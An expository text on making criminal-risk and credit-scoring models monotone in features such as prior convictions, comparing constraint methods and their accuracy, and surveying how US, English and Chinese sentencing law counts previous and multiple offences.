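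A network with non-negative weights may be unable to produce a risk score that levels off. Most modern networks use the ReLU activation, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, explain that a ReLU network with non-negative weights can learn only convex functions, whose slope never decreases. Each further conviction would therefore have to add at least as much risk as the one before. But among federal offenders, the first criminal history point is associated with the largest rise in rearrests. S-shaped activations such as the sigmoid let a score level off, but networks that use them are harder to train because these activations are almost flat over much of their range.

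Sartor and colleagues show that negative weights solve the problem if they come in pairs. A layer with only negative weights reverses the order of its inputs, and a second one restores it. For example, the function

f(x) = 2 − max(0, 2 − x)

gives 0, 1 and 2 for zero, one and two convictions, then stays at 2. It multiplies by −1 twice, and no ReLU network with only non-negative weights could produce it. Sartor and colleagues prove that four layers of this kind are enough to approximate any monotone function. The version they tested accepts weights of either sign and flips the input to the activation wherever a weight is negative.

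According to *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026), companies have already patented and deployed recurrent networks with constrained weights to produce indicators of credit risk. These networks read a sequence of records in order.

A lattice is a table of scores for chosen combinations of features, such as 0, 2, 5 or 10 priors with 0, 1 or 3 juvenile charges. The model interpolates between these scores. If no entry is lower than the neighbouring entry with a smaller count, the interpolated scores are also monotone. Tables grow quickly as features are added, so practical systems combine many small ones.

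XGBoost, the boosted-tree method from the bladder cancer study, also has a monotone mode, which rejects any split that would give the branch with more priors a lower value and stops later splits from undoing that order. Each tree is then monotone, so the sum of their outputs is too. This guarantee depends on the software working correctly, and Sharma and Wehrheim's search found violations in two models from an algorithm that was supposed to prevent them.

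### Penalties and certificates

A developer can also leave the network unrestricted and add a penalty during training:

λ · Σ max(0, −∂f/∂x)²

Here ∂f/∂x is the slope of the score with respect to a constrained feature. The penalty is zero where the slope is zero or positive, and grows with the square of the slope where it is negative. The sum covers the constrained features at a sample of points, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to accuracy. If violations remain after training, the developer raises λ and trains again.

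The penalty works with almost any network, but it does not guarantee monotonicity between the sampled points. Sartor and colleagues note that many developers calculate it only at the training cases. Monotonicity may therefore fail for people unlike those in the data, and an edited copy of a defendant is often unlike them.

Checking one feature at a time can miss the remaining violations. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) trained a network with such a penalty on the Broward County data and examined one defendant. The score always moved in the right direction when they varied each of four criminal-record counts separately, but they found a violation when they changed several counts together. This can happen because the first change produces a different record, and the next change may affect the score differently for that record. Checking one feature at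 a time is enough only if the checks cover every record along the way.

Liu and colleagues therefore look for the lowest slope anywhere. A two-layer ReLU network has the form

f(x) = Σ aᵢ · ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ),

and its slope with respect to feature ℓ is

∂f/∂xₗ = Σ zᵢ · aᵢ · wᵢₗ,

where zᵢ is 1 if unit i is active and 0 if it is not. The slope depends on the input only through which units are active. Finding its lowest value is a mixed-integer program, meaning a search over some quantities that vary continuously and others that must be whole numbers. Their procedure has four steps:

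1. Train the network with the penalty, starting at λ = 1.
2. Give a solver the range of each input and ask for the lowest slope in any constrained feature.
3. If that slope is zero or more, stop. The network is monotone for every input in the range.
4. Otherwise, multiply λ by ten and train again.

The solver can stop early if it proves a lower bound on the slope that is zero or higher, because that is enough for the network to pass.

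The check took less than four seconds on a 48-core computer for a network with 100 units in its first layer. For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues certify two layers at a time. This method can reject a network that is monotone overall, because one pair of layers may reverse an order that a later pair restores. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) finds that the check is harder still for sigmoid networks, which explains why most checkers either handle only networks made of straight-line pieces or sometimes fail to reach an answer.

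### A limit on the slope

Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, avoid the separate check. They developed their method to select particle collisions at CERN, the European physics laboratory. It starts with a network g whose slope in each input always lies between −L and L, a property called a Lipschitz bound. It then adds a straight line for each constrained feature:

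f(x) = g(x) + L · (x₁ + … + xₖ).

The slope of f in those features lies between 0 and 2L, so f never decreases as they increase. If L is 1 and g falls by 0.7 when a conviction is added, f still rises by 0.3.

The risk levels off only where g falls at exactly the rate L, which cancels the line. Nolte and colleagues keep g within its limit by scaling down its weights, but a scaled ReLU network often can't reach the limit. They instead use an activation that sorts its inputs, because sorting preserves the slope. The bound also prevents sudden jumps, since one more conviction can't raise the score by more than 2L. If the first conviction makes a large difference, the developer has to choose L large enough to allow for it.

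| Method | Where monotonicity holds |
|---|---|
| Constrained weights | Every input |
| Lattices | Every input |
| Monotone boosted trees | Every input |
| Penalty alone | No guarantee; the developer checks only sampled points |
| Penalty with certification | Every input in the range given to the solver |
| Limited slope plus a straight line | Every input |

### Accuracy on the Broward County and loan data

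Researchers usually compare these methods on two datasets. One is a version of the Broward County data with 6,172 people and 13 features. Models must be monotone in four of those features: adult priors, juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanors and other offences. The other dataset has about half a million loans from the American lender Lending Club. The predicted risk of default must not fall as past bankruptcies or the debt-to-income ratio increase, and must not rise as credit score, income or length of employment increase.

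The newest figures come from *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026), which tests a type of network that learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight.

| Method | Source | Accuracy, Broward County | Accuracy, loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep lattice network | Liu and colleagues | 67.9% | 65.1% |
| Monotone XGBoost | Liu and colleagues | 68.5% | 63.7% |
| Non-negative weights | Liu and colleagues | 67.3% | 65.1% |
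| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | Sartor and colleagues | 69.3% | 65.2% |
| Penalty with certification | Liu and colleagues | 68.8% | 65.2% |
| Limited slope plus a straight line | Nolte and colleagues | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| Weights of either sign, flipped activation | Sartor and colleagues | 69.5% | 65.4% |
| Monotone Kolmogorov-Arnold network | *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* | 69.6% | 65.5% |

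Most of these differences are tiny. Liu and colleagues tested on 1,235 people from Broward County, so half a percentage point is about six people. The two versions of non-negative weights differ by two points, more than most of the methods differ from each other, perhaps because of the activation function. *Learning Monotonic Probabilities with a Generative Cost Model* (2025) also reports that a basic network with positive weights did poorly on most of its datasets.

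Nolte and colleagues reached 69.3 percent with 37 learned parameters, while the certified network reached 68.8 percent with 23,112. A very small model can evidently extract most of the information about reoffending in these 13 features.

Every model in the table is constrained, so the table can't show how much performance a model loses by being monotonic. Measuring that requires an unconstrained model trained on the same data. Chen and Zhang compared the two using additive models, which learn a separate curve for each feature and add up the results. They constrained the curves with a penalty and tested each model on 1,803 Broward County defendants.

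| Model | Error rate | Reoffenders missed | Others wrongly predicted to reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 33.7% | 335 | 272 |
| Additive, unconstrained | 34.0% | 341 | 272 |
| Additive, constrained | 33.4% | 354 | 248 |

The constrained model made 5 fewer errors than the neural network and 11 fewer than the unconstrained additive model, too few to show that it is better. It wrongly predicted reoffending for 24 fewer people than either model did, but missed 13 to 19 more reoffenders. The constraint may not be the cause of this shift, since slightly lowering all the scores would have the same effect. Still, a court that looked only at overall error rates would not notice it.

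In most tests, constrained credit models were about as accurate as unconstrained ones. On applications for home-equity loans, Chen and Zhang report errors of 27.0 percent with constraints and 27.3 and 27.8 percent without. The main exception is *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, in which Wang and Gupta (2020) predicted missed payments among 30,000 credit-card users in Taiwan. In a model with 24 features, six constraints on repayment history lowered test accuracy from 82.02 to 80.86 percent.

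Wang and Gupta attribute this drop to chance variation in the test sample, because accuracy on the training data barely changed. The drop amounts to about 70 of the 6,000 people in the test set. If both models were tested on the same 6,000 people, chance would be a likely explanation only if their predictions differed for about 1,200 of them. That seems like a lot for two models with such similar training results, so the constraints may have lowered accuracy here.

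Near-equal accuracy shows that a developer can remove violations without making predictions much worse for typical cases, but not that the required order is correct. Few defendants have three juvenile felonies, so a model can rank them either way with little effect on its overall accuracy. In the credit-card data, only 122 training examples were three or more months overdue. The unconstrained model that Wang and Gupta trained on two features predicted a lower risk of default for people five or six months behind than for people two or three months behind. Correcting this changed test accuracy by 0.05 points.

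### Felonies against misdemeanors

A model can be monotone in every feature and still treat a less serious record more harshly. Pairwise monotonicity is meant to prevent this. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, distinguish two forms of it. Let m be the number of misdemeanors and n the number of felonies, with everything else held fixed. Both forms require, for any positive number c, that

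f(m + c, n) ≤ f(m, n + c).

Under the strong form, an extra felony must raise the score at least as much as an extra misdemeanor for all values of m and n. The weak form requires this only when m and n are equal.

Chen and Ye trained three additive-style models on the Broward County data. The counts are again probably of juvenile charges. The table shows how much different records added to each model's score, compared with a record with no such charges.

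| Record | Unconstrained | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 felony | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 2 felonies | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| 3 felonies | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 1 felony and 1 misdemeanor | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 3 misdemeanors | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

In the unconstrained model, three felonies add 0.37 to a defendant's log-odds, while one felony and one misdemeanor add 0.65. If a defendant with neither kind of charge has a 40 percent risk, three felonies raise it to 49 percent, and one of each raises it to 56 percent. Chen and Ye call 0.65 almost double 0.37, which overstates the difference in risk because the scale is logarithmic. Still, the model wrongly rates three felonies as less risky than one of each, and the difference is large enough to move some people into a higher risk category.

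The weak form doesn't fully correct this. In that model, two felonies add 0.37, while one felony and one misdemeanor add 0.50, because a second felony adds only 0.04 and a first misdemeanor adds 0.17. The weak form doesn't compare those two additions because the felony and misdemeanor counts are already unequal before either is made.

No ordinary additive model can solve the problem while letting the effect of felonies level off. In such a model, a misdemeanor adds the same amount whatever the number of felonies, and under the strong form that amount can't exceed what any additional felony adds. So if further felonies eventually add nothing, a misdemeanor must add nothing either. Chen and Ye avoid this by giving the two counts a joint table of scores, so that a misdemeanor can matter less once someone has several felonies.

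The Public Safety Assessment satisfies the weak form by a tie and violates the strong form for the same reason. A person with two felony convictions gets one point toward the new-arrest total, while a person with one felony and one misdemeanor conviction gets two, assuming neither has been to jail or prison.

Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the score. Chen and Ye repeat the incentive argument and add that justice requires felonies to count for more. But a risk score is a prediction, and in the federal data, more serious convictions aren't consistently associated with more rearrests. A first misdemeanor may also reveal more about someone than a second felony.

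The strong constraint also nearly tripled the contribution of three misdemeanors, from 0.20 in the weak model to 0.55, which Chen and Ye don't discuss. For the defendant with a 40 percent starting risk, three misdemeanors would mean a risk of 54 percent instead of 45. A rule meant to put felonies first thus made the model much harsher toward people with only misdemeanors. Error rates barely differed, at 34.3 percent for the strong form, 33.5 percent for the weak one, and 34.1 percent for the unconstrained additive model.

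Chen and Ye enforce these rules with penalties calculated on an evenly spaced grid, and they note that no certification method yet covers all three kinds of monotonicity. Even without one, a reader can check every combination of up to three charges of each type, because the joint table has only 16 entries for that range.

### Recent and old missed payments

Credit scoring has the same problem with time and severity. A payment missed last year should usually count for more than one missed five years ago. Chen and Ye require only the weak form of this rule, because a person's first old missed payment may be more informative than their sixth recent one. Chen and Zhang found that an unconstrained model violated the rule on the home-equity data and that the constrained model corrected the violation. They compare the rule to the practice of removing missed payments from credit records after about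 seven years.

Chen and Ye require the strong form for severity, so a payment over 90 days late must always count for more than one 60 to 89 days late, which must count for more than one 30 to 59 days late. In their example of a model that satisfied only the weak form, a borrower with one late payment of each kind had a risk contribution of 3.9. If the 30-to-59-day delay became a second 60-to-89-day delay, the contribution fell to 3.4, so the borrower could improve their credit score by waiting another month to pay.

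The incentive argument is stronger for credit than for crime, because borrowers can easily choose when to pay and have a clear reason to care about their scores. Chen and Ye add that if enough borrowers learned to avoid the penalized combination, lenders would have little data on it and might never discover the mistake.

### Duties to individuals

Most research on fair algorithms compares groups, for example by checking whether a model approves men and women at similar rates. Wang and Gupta argue that monotonicity is a different kind of ethical requirement, a deontological one, which sets a duty toward each person instead of judging a policy by its overall results. One such duty is never to penalize someone for a good attribute, such as paying a bill early. Another is to favor the less fortunate person when two people are otherwise alike.

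Their legal examples include fines that increase the longer a car is illegally parked, and a preference for not punishing first-time offenders more harshly than repeat offenders. A monotone model satisfies such a rule for every person, including people unlike anyone in its training data. A group statistic can look acceptable even when a model treats individuals unfairly. For instance, a lender could approve the same share of punctual and late payers, yet reject many punctual payers whom it would have accepted with a worse record.

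Conversely, a monotone model can produce averages in the wrong order. Suppose a program gives everyone under 30 a risk score of 60 and everyone else a score of 30, whatever their record. If half of the people with one prior are under 30, but only a fifth of those with two priors are, the average score is 45 for people with one prior and 36 for people with two, even though adding a conviction never lowers anyone's score.

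Wang and Gupta prove a limit on how large such a reversal can be. If f never falls when a person moves from group j to group k, with other features fixed, and no score is negative, then

average score in j ≤ C · average score in k.

C is the largest ratio between the share of group j and the share of group k that have the same other features. In the example, that ratio is 50 to 20 for people under 30, so C is 2.5. The average for one prior can therefore be at most 2.5 times the average for two priors. The actual ratio is 1.25, so the limit is loose, and it becomes looser as the groups become less alike.

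Monotonicity constraints can also improve measures of fairness between groups. Wang and Gupta trained models to rank 619,327 requests for school funding and required them to favor poorer schools and projects that reached more students. They measured how far the selection rate for any poorer group fell below the rate for a richer one. In models with 28 features, the constraints reduced the largest gap from 0.0075 to 0.0026. Among projects that deserved selection, they reduced it only from 0.0040 to 0.0033. Both gaps were already small without the constraints, which did not change how well the models ranked projects.

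This result doesn't carry over to racial gaps in criminal justice. The school models were constrained on poverty itself, so the rule directly helped the disadvantaged group. A constraint on prior arrests only stops an arrest from lowering the score. If police arrest black residents more often for the same conduct, a monotone model can still give them higher scores. Wang and Gupta acknowledge that features linked to a sensitive attribute can cause indirect discrimination, and they describe monotonicity as one tool among several.

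### When the assumption is wrong

More data can't correct a mistaken constraint. Suppose that among people under 30, the reoffending rate is 60 percent for those with one prior and 57 percent for those with two, with equally many people in each group. If a model's estimate can't fall as priors increase, the best it can do is assign both groups 58.5 percent. It then underestimates the risk for the first group and overestimates it for the second, but passes the direction test because the second prior doesn't change its estimate. The same thing happened on a larger scale in the bladder cancer model, where the constraint left three important features almost unused.

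Wang and Gupta accept that a constraint can lower measured accuracy when both the training and the test data are biased. They give the example of a hiring model that learns to mark down applicants with long experience because past employers discriminated by age. Enforcing the constraint makes the model fairer, though it agrees less with the data. But a wrong constraint also reduces agreement with the data, so a developer can't tell from the drop in accuracy whether the data are biased or the constraint is wrong.

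*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025), a benchmark of boosted trees on five public credit datasets, includes a test that deliberately applies constraints in the wrong direction. Developers can use the same test to check their own constraints. If the reversed constraint lowers accuracy much more than the intended one does, the data support the intended direction. If neither has much effect, the data contain little evidence either way, and the constraint rests on the developer's judgment.

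The argument from duty also applies better to decisions than to predictions. If the data clearly contradict the required order, a court could leave the risk estimate unchanged and apply the rule only when it decides on bail. The court would then sometimes have to detain a person with a lower estimated risk than someone it released.

### Language models

None of these methods applies directly to a language model that reads a case file. The model receives the number of priors only as text, and the word "three" is not a larger input than the word "two". *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (2026) builds monotonicity into parts of a language model to make it more robust, but this constrains calculations inside the network and doesn't ensure that a longer criminal record leads to a harsher answer.

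Alternatively, the language model can extract facts from the file and pass them to a separate monotone model. A person can check the extraction by counting the convictions. But the monotonicity guarantee covers only the second step. If the language model finds three convictions in a file but only two in a copy edited to list four, the risk score can still fall. It might also read another field differently after the edit, such as whether the defendant has a job. A court that already has the counts in a database, as in Broward County, can use the monotone model without a language model.

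A second approach corrects the scores afterwards. The program has the language model score the case and every milder version of it, then reports the highest score. Every milder version of a case is also a milder version of any worse case, so the reported score can't fall as the record grows. If the model gives scores of 3, 5, 4 and 6 for zero to three priors, the corrected scores are 3, 5, 5 and 6. A court that would rather err toward release could use the lowest score among the case and its worse versions, up to some maximum record. With a maximum of three priors, that gives 3, 4, 4 and 6.

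This correction requires many runs of the model. The case of a man with a felony charge, three adult priors, one juvenile felony and one juvenile misdemeanor has 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 versions, counting the original. The program must also store the answers and reuse them, because a fresh run could change the highest score. Someone must also be able to write the milder versions, which is easy with a form and hard with a long case file. Nolte and colleagues describe a similar correction for ordinary neural networks, in which a solver looks for violations each time the model makes a prediction. They note that its running time rises steeply with the number of constrained features and the size of the model.

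Nobody appears to have published a test of either approach on bail or sentencing. For the third option, training on edited pairs, Wang, Tian and colleagues tested a related approach on guilty verdicts. Their fine-tuned model handled new pairs of the same kind well but convicted everyone when it was given only an accusation. Like a penalty, such training acts only on the cases it includes.

Even the direct effect of training on a pair is uncertain. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) studies whether a model's outputs move in the expected direction when developers strengthen a preference in its training data. It concludes that the strictest forms of this property are unlikely to hold when developers fine-tune language models. A developer who adds pairs in which the longer record gets the harsher answer therefore has to test the model on new cases, including cases edited in other ways.

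## How sentencing law counts previous and multiple offences

A direction test on sentences needs a defensible order, and sentencing law is the obvious source. If the law requires a longer sentence for an extra offence, a tester can use a strict test, in which the output must rise. If the law allows the sentence to stay the same but not to fall, only a weak test is sound, in which the output must not fall. If the extra offence can lawfully shorten the sentence, neither test is sound. All three situations occur in practice.

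### Three theories of previous convictions

Legal theorists call the extra punishment for having a criminal record the recidivist premium. They disagree about whether courts should impose it and how it should grow.

The flat-rate theory bases the sentence only on the current offence. George Fletcher and Richard Singer defended this view by arguing that the offender has already served the punishment for the earlier crime, so a longer sentence now would punish that crime twice. Critics object that the theory leaves no room for leniency toward someone who breaks the law once after decades of good conduct.

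Andrew von Hirsch and Martin Wasik defend progressive loss of mitigation, under which a first offender gets a discount because anyone can have a lapse. The discount shrinks with each conviction until it runs out, and further convictions then do not affect the sentence. Julian Roberts objects that an offender's record continues to affect how much blame they deserve, because reoffending after a court has censured them makes them more culpable, much as planning the crime does.

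Under the cumulative theory, every conviction adds to the sentence. Its supporters mostly appeal to deterrence and public protection. Youngjae Lee argues that repeat offenders deserve more blame, and so a harsher sentence, because a convicted person has a duty to arrange their life so as not to offend again, and they have failed in it. Critics of the cumulative theory usually object that a petty thief with a long record can receive a longer sentence than a first-time robber.

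Here is an invented example for one offence, with n previous convictions and sentences in months:

| Theory | Formula | n = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat rate | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Progressive loss of mitigation | 12 − 2 · max(0, 3 − n) | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Cumulative | 6 + 2n | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 26 |

No curve falls, so all three theories support a weak test. Only the cumulative theory supports a strict test for every record. Progressive loss of mitigation supports a strict test only while some of the discount remains. The two rising curves are identical up to the third conviction, so a tester who adds convictions only to short records can't tell which theory a model's sentences fit.

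### The US federal guidelines

A federal judge in the United States starts from a recommended sentencing range in months. The range depends on the defendant's criminal history category and on an offence level from 1 to 43, which reflects the seriousness of the crime. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Primer on Criminal History* (2026) describes the range as advisory, and judges must consider other factors too.

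The manual in force in October 2026 dates from November 2025. The next amendments take effect on 1 November 2026 unless Congress acts against them (U.S. Sentencing Commission, *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts*, 2026). They leave the table of ranges unchanged (U.S. Sentencing Commission, *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines*, 2026). Bishop reports that the Commission declined to act on several larger changes (*Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda*, 2026).

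Under the rules in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Annotated 2025 Chapter 4* (2025), a defendant gets:

- 3 points for each previous prison sentence of more than 13 months
- 2 points for each other prison sentence of at least 60 days
- 1 point for each other sentence, such as probation or a fine, up to 4 points in total

A defendant who already has at least 7 points gets one more for committing the new offence while under another sentence, including probation or parole. At offence level 7, the totals lead to these ranges:

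| Points | Category | Range in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | I | 0–6 |
| 2–3 | II | 2–8 |
| 4–6 | III | 4–10 |
| 7–9 | IV | 8–14 |
| 10–12 | V | 12–18 |
| 13 or more | VI | 15–21 |

Suppose a defendant has 12 points, and a tester adds a recent three-year prison sentence to the defendant's record. The total rises to 15, which moves the defendant from Category V to Category VI and raises the range from 12–18 months to 15–21. If the tester adds another such sentence, the total rises to 18, but the range stays at 15–21 because there is no higher category. In November 2025, the Commission deleted a provision for cases in which the category understated a defendant's record, but a judge can still go above the range under the general sentencing statute.

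Smaller additions often have no effect either. For totals from 0 to 12, one more point changes the category only if the defendant starts with 1, 3, 6, 9 or 12. Three more points always change it, because no category below VI is more than three points wide. A strict test on the range is therefore sound at offence level 7 if the added conviction earns 3 points and the defendant starts with at most 12. It is never sound at offence level 1, where the range is 0–6 months in every category.

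This rule applies to the range, not the sentence. The ranges for Categories V and VI overlap, so a judge could sentence the defendant with 12 points to 17 months and the defendant with 15 points to 15 months without leaving the guidelines. A tester who asks a language model for a single number of months can't justify a strict test by this rule alone.

The Commission cites greater blame, deterrence, public protection and poor prospects of rehabilitation as reasons for counting previous convictions. It wants to send a clear message that repeated crime increases the need for punishment "with each recurrence". This is the cumulative theory, although the sentencing ranges stop rising once a defendant reaches 13 criminal history points.

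### Convictions that earn few or no points

Old convictions eventually stop counting. A prison sentence of more than 13 months counts if a court imposed it within 15 years before the new offence began, or if the defendant was still in prison on that sentence during those 15 years. For other adult sentences, the limit is ten years. A 14-month sentence imposed 12 years before the new offence therefore adds 3 points, while a 13-month sentence imposed on the same day adds none. For crimes committed before the age of 18, the limit is usually five years.

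Convictions from foreign and tribal courts never count, and neither do convictions for loitering, public intoxication or speeding. Convictions for some other offences, such as trespassing or writing a bad cheque, count only if they led to at least 30 days in prison or more than a year of probation, or if the offence resembles the current one. Minor sentences can add at most 4 points in total, so a fifth fine or term of probation adds no points.

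The guidelines treat two earlier sentences as a single sentence if the defendant was not arrested between the two crimes and a court imposed both sentences on the same day. In the Commission's example, a defendant received five years for one robbery and four for another. The two sentences add 3 points instead of 6, plus 1 because the second robbery was also a violent crime.

Under the federal guidelines, criminal history points depend on the length of the sentence for the earlier crime, not on whether that crime was a felony. The Commission chose this measure because jurisdictions define and punish crimes differently. A felony that led to probation earns 1 point, while a misdemeanor that led to 90 days in jail earns 2. So the guidelines don't follow pairwise monotonicity, which Chen and Ye built into their recidivism models. If a tester changes an earlier misdemeanor to a felony without stating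 the sentence, the points could rise or fall, but they cannot fall if the sentence stays the same.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission explains that a sentence counts as "prior" if a court imposed it before the current sentencing, even if it was for a crime the defendant committed after the current one.

The prompt in the 2023 bail experiment gives neither the dates of the convictions nor the sentences, so a reader can't calculate criminal history points under the federal guidelines, and the prompt could support at most a weak test.

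### The career offender rule

One conviction can also have a much larger effect than its points alone would have. Under a special rule in the guidelines, an adult whose current crime is a violent or drug-trafficking felony, and who has two earlier felony convictions of either kind, goes into Category VI regardless of points. The offence level often rises as well.

A drug defendant who faces a maximum of 40 years might have an offence level of 33, less 3 for accepting responsibility. With one earlier drug-trafficking conviction worth 3 points, he is in Category II and his range is 108–135 months. A second such earlier conviction would make him a career offender, which would raise his offence level to 34, less the same 3, and put him in Category VI, with a range of 188–235 months. Under the ordinary rules, the second conviction would bring him to only 6 points, or Category III.

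The two ranges don't overlap, so the edit must lengthen every sentence within the guidelines. This makes it a good choice for a strict test. A third qualifying conviction would not change the range again.

### England and Wales

In England and Wales, the Sentencing Act 2020 requires courts to treat a previous conviction as an aggravating factor if that is reasonable given its relevance to the current offence and the time since the conviction. Courts there don't use a points system.

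A recent burglary conviction will normally count against someone who has committed another burglary, but a driving conviction from 20 years ago probably won't. The statute doesn't specify how much a relevant conviction should add, so two judges could follow it and impose quite different sentences.

The Sentencing Council, which writes guidelines for these courts, also advises that frequent convictions may indicate a problem such as addiction, which a community sentence could address better than prison. Adding many minor convictions to a case can therefore give the court a reason for a more lenient sentence, so even a weak test, which requires only that the sentence not become more lenient, is unreliable.

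### China

Since most studies of language models and sentencing use Chinese judgments, the Chinese rule on repeat offenders is particularly useful to testers. Under Article 65 of the Criminal Law, a court must impose a heavier punishment within the statutory range if the defendant meets three conditions:

1. A court previously sentenced the defendant to prison.
2. The defendant committed the new crime within five years of completing that sentence or receiving a pardon.
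3. The new crime also deserves a prison sentence.

The rule excludes crimes of negligence and crimes committed by people under 18. A separate article removes the five-year limit for terrorism, organised crime and crimes against state security. Repeat offenders also can't receive a suspended sentence or parole.

A tester can turn this rule into a strict test by changing one date. The rule doesn't apply if a thief left prison six years before the new theft, but if he left four years before it, the court must punish him more heavily. A second earlier prison term doesn't trigger another mandatory increase, and an earlier fine doesn't meet the first condition, so adding either one supports only a weak test.

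### Several offences in one case

An extra offence may also be another charge in the current case. Courts can order two prison sentences to run consecutively (one after the other) or concurrently (at the same time). Suppose a man gets 12 months for an assault and 2 months for breaking the victim's phone during it. If the sentences are concurrent, he serves 12 months, the same as for the assault alone.

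Under the totality principle in England and Wales, the overall sentence must be proportionate to the offending as a whole. Courts normally use concurrent sentences for offences from the same incident, and may lengthen the main sentence to reflect the other offences. For separate incidents, they often use consecutive sentences but shorten them if the total would be excessive. A court might give 24 months for one burglary but 18 months for each of two, or 36 months in all. Adding the second burglary shortens the term for the first by six months but raises the total by a year. A tester who compares only the sentences for the first charge would wrongly report a monotonicity violation.

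Under Article 69 of China's Criminal Law, the total sentence for multiple offences must be at least as long as the longest single term and no longer than all the terms added together. Terms of three and two years, for example, give a total of between three and five years. The total also can't exceed 20 years, or 25 if the terms add up to 35 or more.

The US federal rules on multiple counts are about to change. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Multiple Counts* (2026) reports that the current rules applied to 10,807 people sentenced in fiscal year 2024, or 18 percent of the cases with complete information. It estimates that the new rules would have left 93 percent of those sentences unchanged.

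For crimes such as robbery and assault, the new rules start with the most serious count and add levels for the number of counts under the same guideline, provided that they involve different victims or different occasions:

| Counts | Levels added |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 4 |
| 6 or more | 5 |

The old rules give less weight to counts that are much less serious than the main one. The U.S. Sentencing Commission gives the example of a defendant convicted of four bank robberies, three at level 22 and one at level 28. The old rules put him at level 31, and the new ones would put him at level 32. Under either version, a fifth robbery at level 22 would not raise his level.

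New rules will change the effect of some edits starting in November. Suppose a defendant has committed a robbery, and a tester adds an unrelated assault of equal seriousness. The old rules add two levels for the assault, but the new ones add none, because the two crimes fall under different guidelines and only the higher level counts. A strict test on this edit would therefore be correct only before November.

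For drug sales and fraud, courts add up the quantities or losses, including those from related crimes that did not lead to a conviction. If a defendant sold 10, 15 and 20 grams of cocaine as part of the same scheme, the court uses the total of 45 grams even if he was convicted of only one sale. Convicting him of all three would leave the offence level the same. A test of whether a model responds to extra crime therefore has to increase the total amount of cocaine, not just the number of convictions.

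### When an extra conviction shortens the sentence

An extra conviction can lower the total sentence. In a federal robbery case, possessing a gun adds five offence levels. If prosecutors also obtain a separate conviction for using the gun, the defendant must serve at least five more years after the robbery sentence. However, the court drops the five levels to avoid counting the gun twice.

A robber in Category II whose offence level would be 30 without the gun faces a range of 188–235 months if the gun adds five levels. If he is instead convicted separately of the gun offence, the range is 108–135 months for the robbery plus 60 for the gun, or 168–195 in total. The extra conviction lowers the bottom of the range by 20 months and the top by 40. The judge could still impose a longer sentence, but a model that followed the guidelines would appear to violate monotonicity.

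Credit for a related sentence has a similar effect on the new term. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Annotated 2025 Chapter 5* (2025) gives the example of a man convicted in federal court of selling 90 grams of cocaine. He has served six months of a nine-month state sentence for selling another 25 grams. The federal court holds him responsible for all 115 grams, which leads to a range of 12–18 months, and settles on a total of 13 months. It subtracts the six months served and imposes a seven-month sentence, to run concurrently with the rest of the state sentence.

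If the state had never prosecuted him, the federal court could still have counted the 25 grams, and his federal sentence would have been the full 13 months. The state conviction thus reduces the new term from 13 months to 7. It also adds no criminal history points, because it concerns conduct that the federal sentence already covers. He still spends 13 months in prison from the start of the state sentence, so he gains no overall advantage over someone who serves the whole term on the federal conviction.

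This adjustment applies only while the defendant is still serving the related sentence. If he has completed that sentence, the guidelines don't require credit for it, although the judge may take it into account. If he committed the new crime while serving a prison sentence, the new term must be consecutive. A description that mentions only "a nine-month state sentence" therefore doesn't give enough information to determine whether the new term should be longer or shorter.

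### Which edits support which test

A strict test prevents a model from passing by giving the same sentence every time, but the law supports such a test only for narrowly defined edits to a case. These rules concern sentencing, so they don't settle how previous or multiple offences should affect bail decisions.

| Edit, with the other facts unchanged | Sound test |
|---|---|
| US federal: add a prison sentence that earns 3 points, at offence level 7 and with at most 12 points before | Strict for the range, none for a single sentence |
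| US federal: add the second felony conviction in the career offender example | Strict for the range and for any sentence within it |
| China: move the end of an earlier prison sentence from six years before the new crime to four, with the other conditions met | Strict |
| England and Wales: add one recent, similar conviction | Weak |
| US federal: add a conviction that is too old or too minor to count | Weak for the range |
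| England and Wales or China: add another offence to the current case | Weak for the total, none for the sentence on each charge |
| England and Wales: add many minor convictions that suggest an addiction | None |
| US federal: change an earlier misdemeanor to a felony without stating the sentence | None |
| US federal: add a separate gun conviction to an armed robbery | None |
| US federal: add a conviction for related conduct whose sentence the defendant is still serving | None for the new term |

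## Facts that can raise or lower a sentence

An extra conviction usually counts against a defendant, whether the court is considering blame or danger. A double-edged fact, such as youth, can push a sentence either way. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018) explain in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* that youth makes an offender less blameworthy but more likely to offend again.

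The conflict arises because a sentence serves several purposes. Retribution matches the punishment to the offender's blame, while incapacitation prevents crime by keeping dangerous people locked up. Courts may also want to deter or reform the offender. If a judge considers only blame, B, and risk, R, and gives them the weights a and d, a new fact changes the sentence by

ΔS = a · ΔB + d · ΔR.

A recent conviction for a similar crime usually raises both the defendant's blameworthiness and the risk of reoffending, so it can't lower the sentence, whatever weight the judge gives each factor. Youth lowers blameworthiness but raises the risk of reoffending, so whether it raises or lowers the sentence depends on the weights. Few laws state these weights, and two judges in the same courthouse may use different ones.

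### Youth

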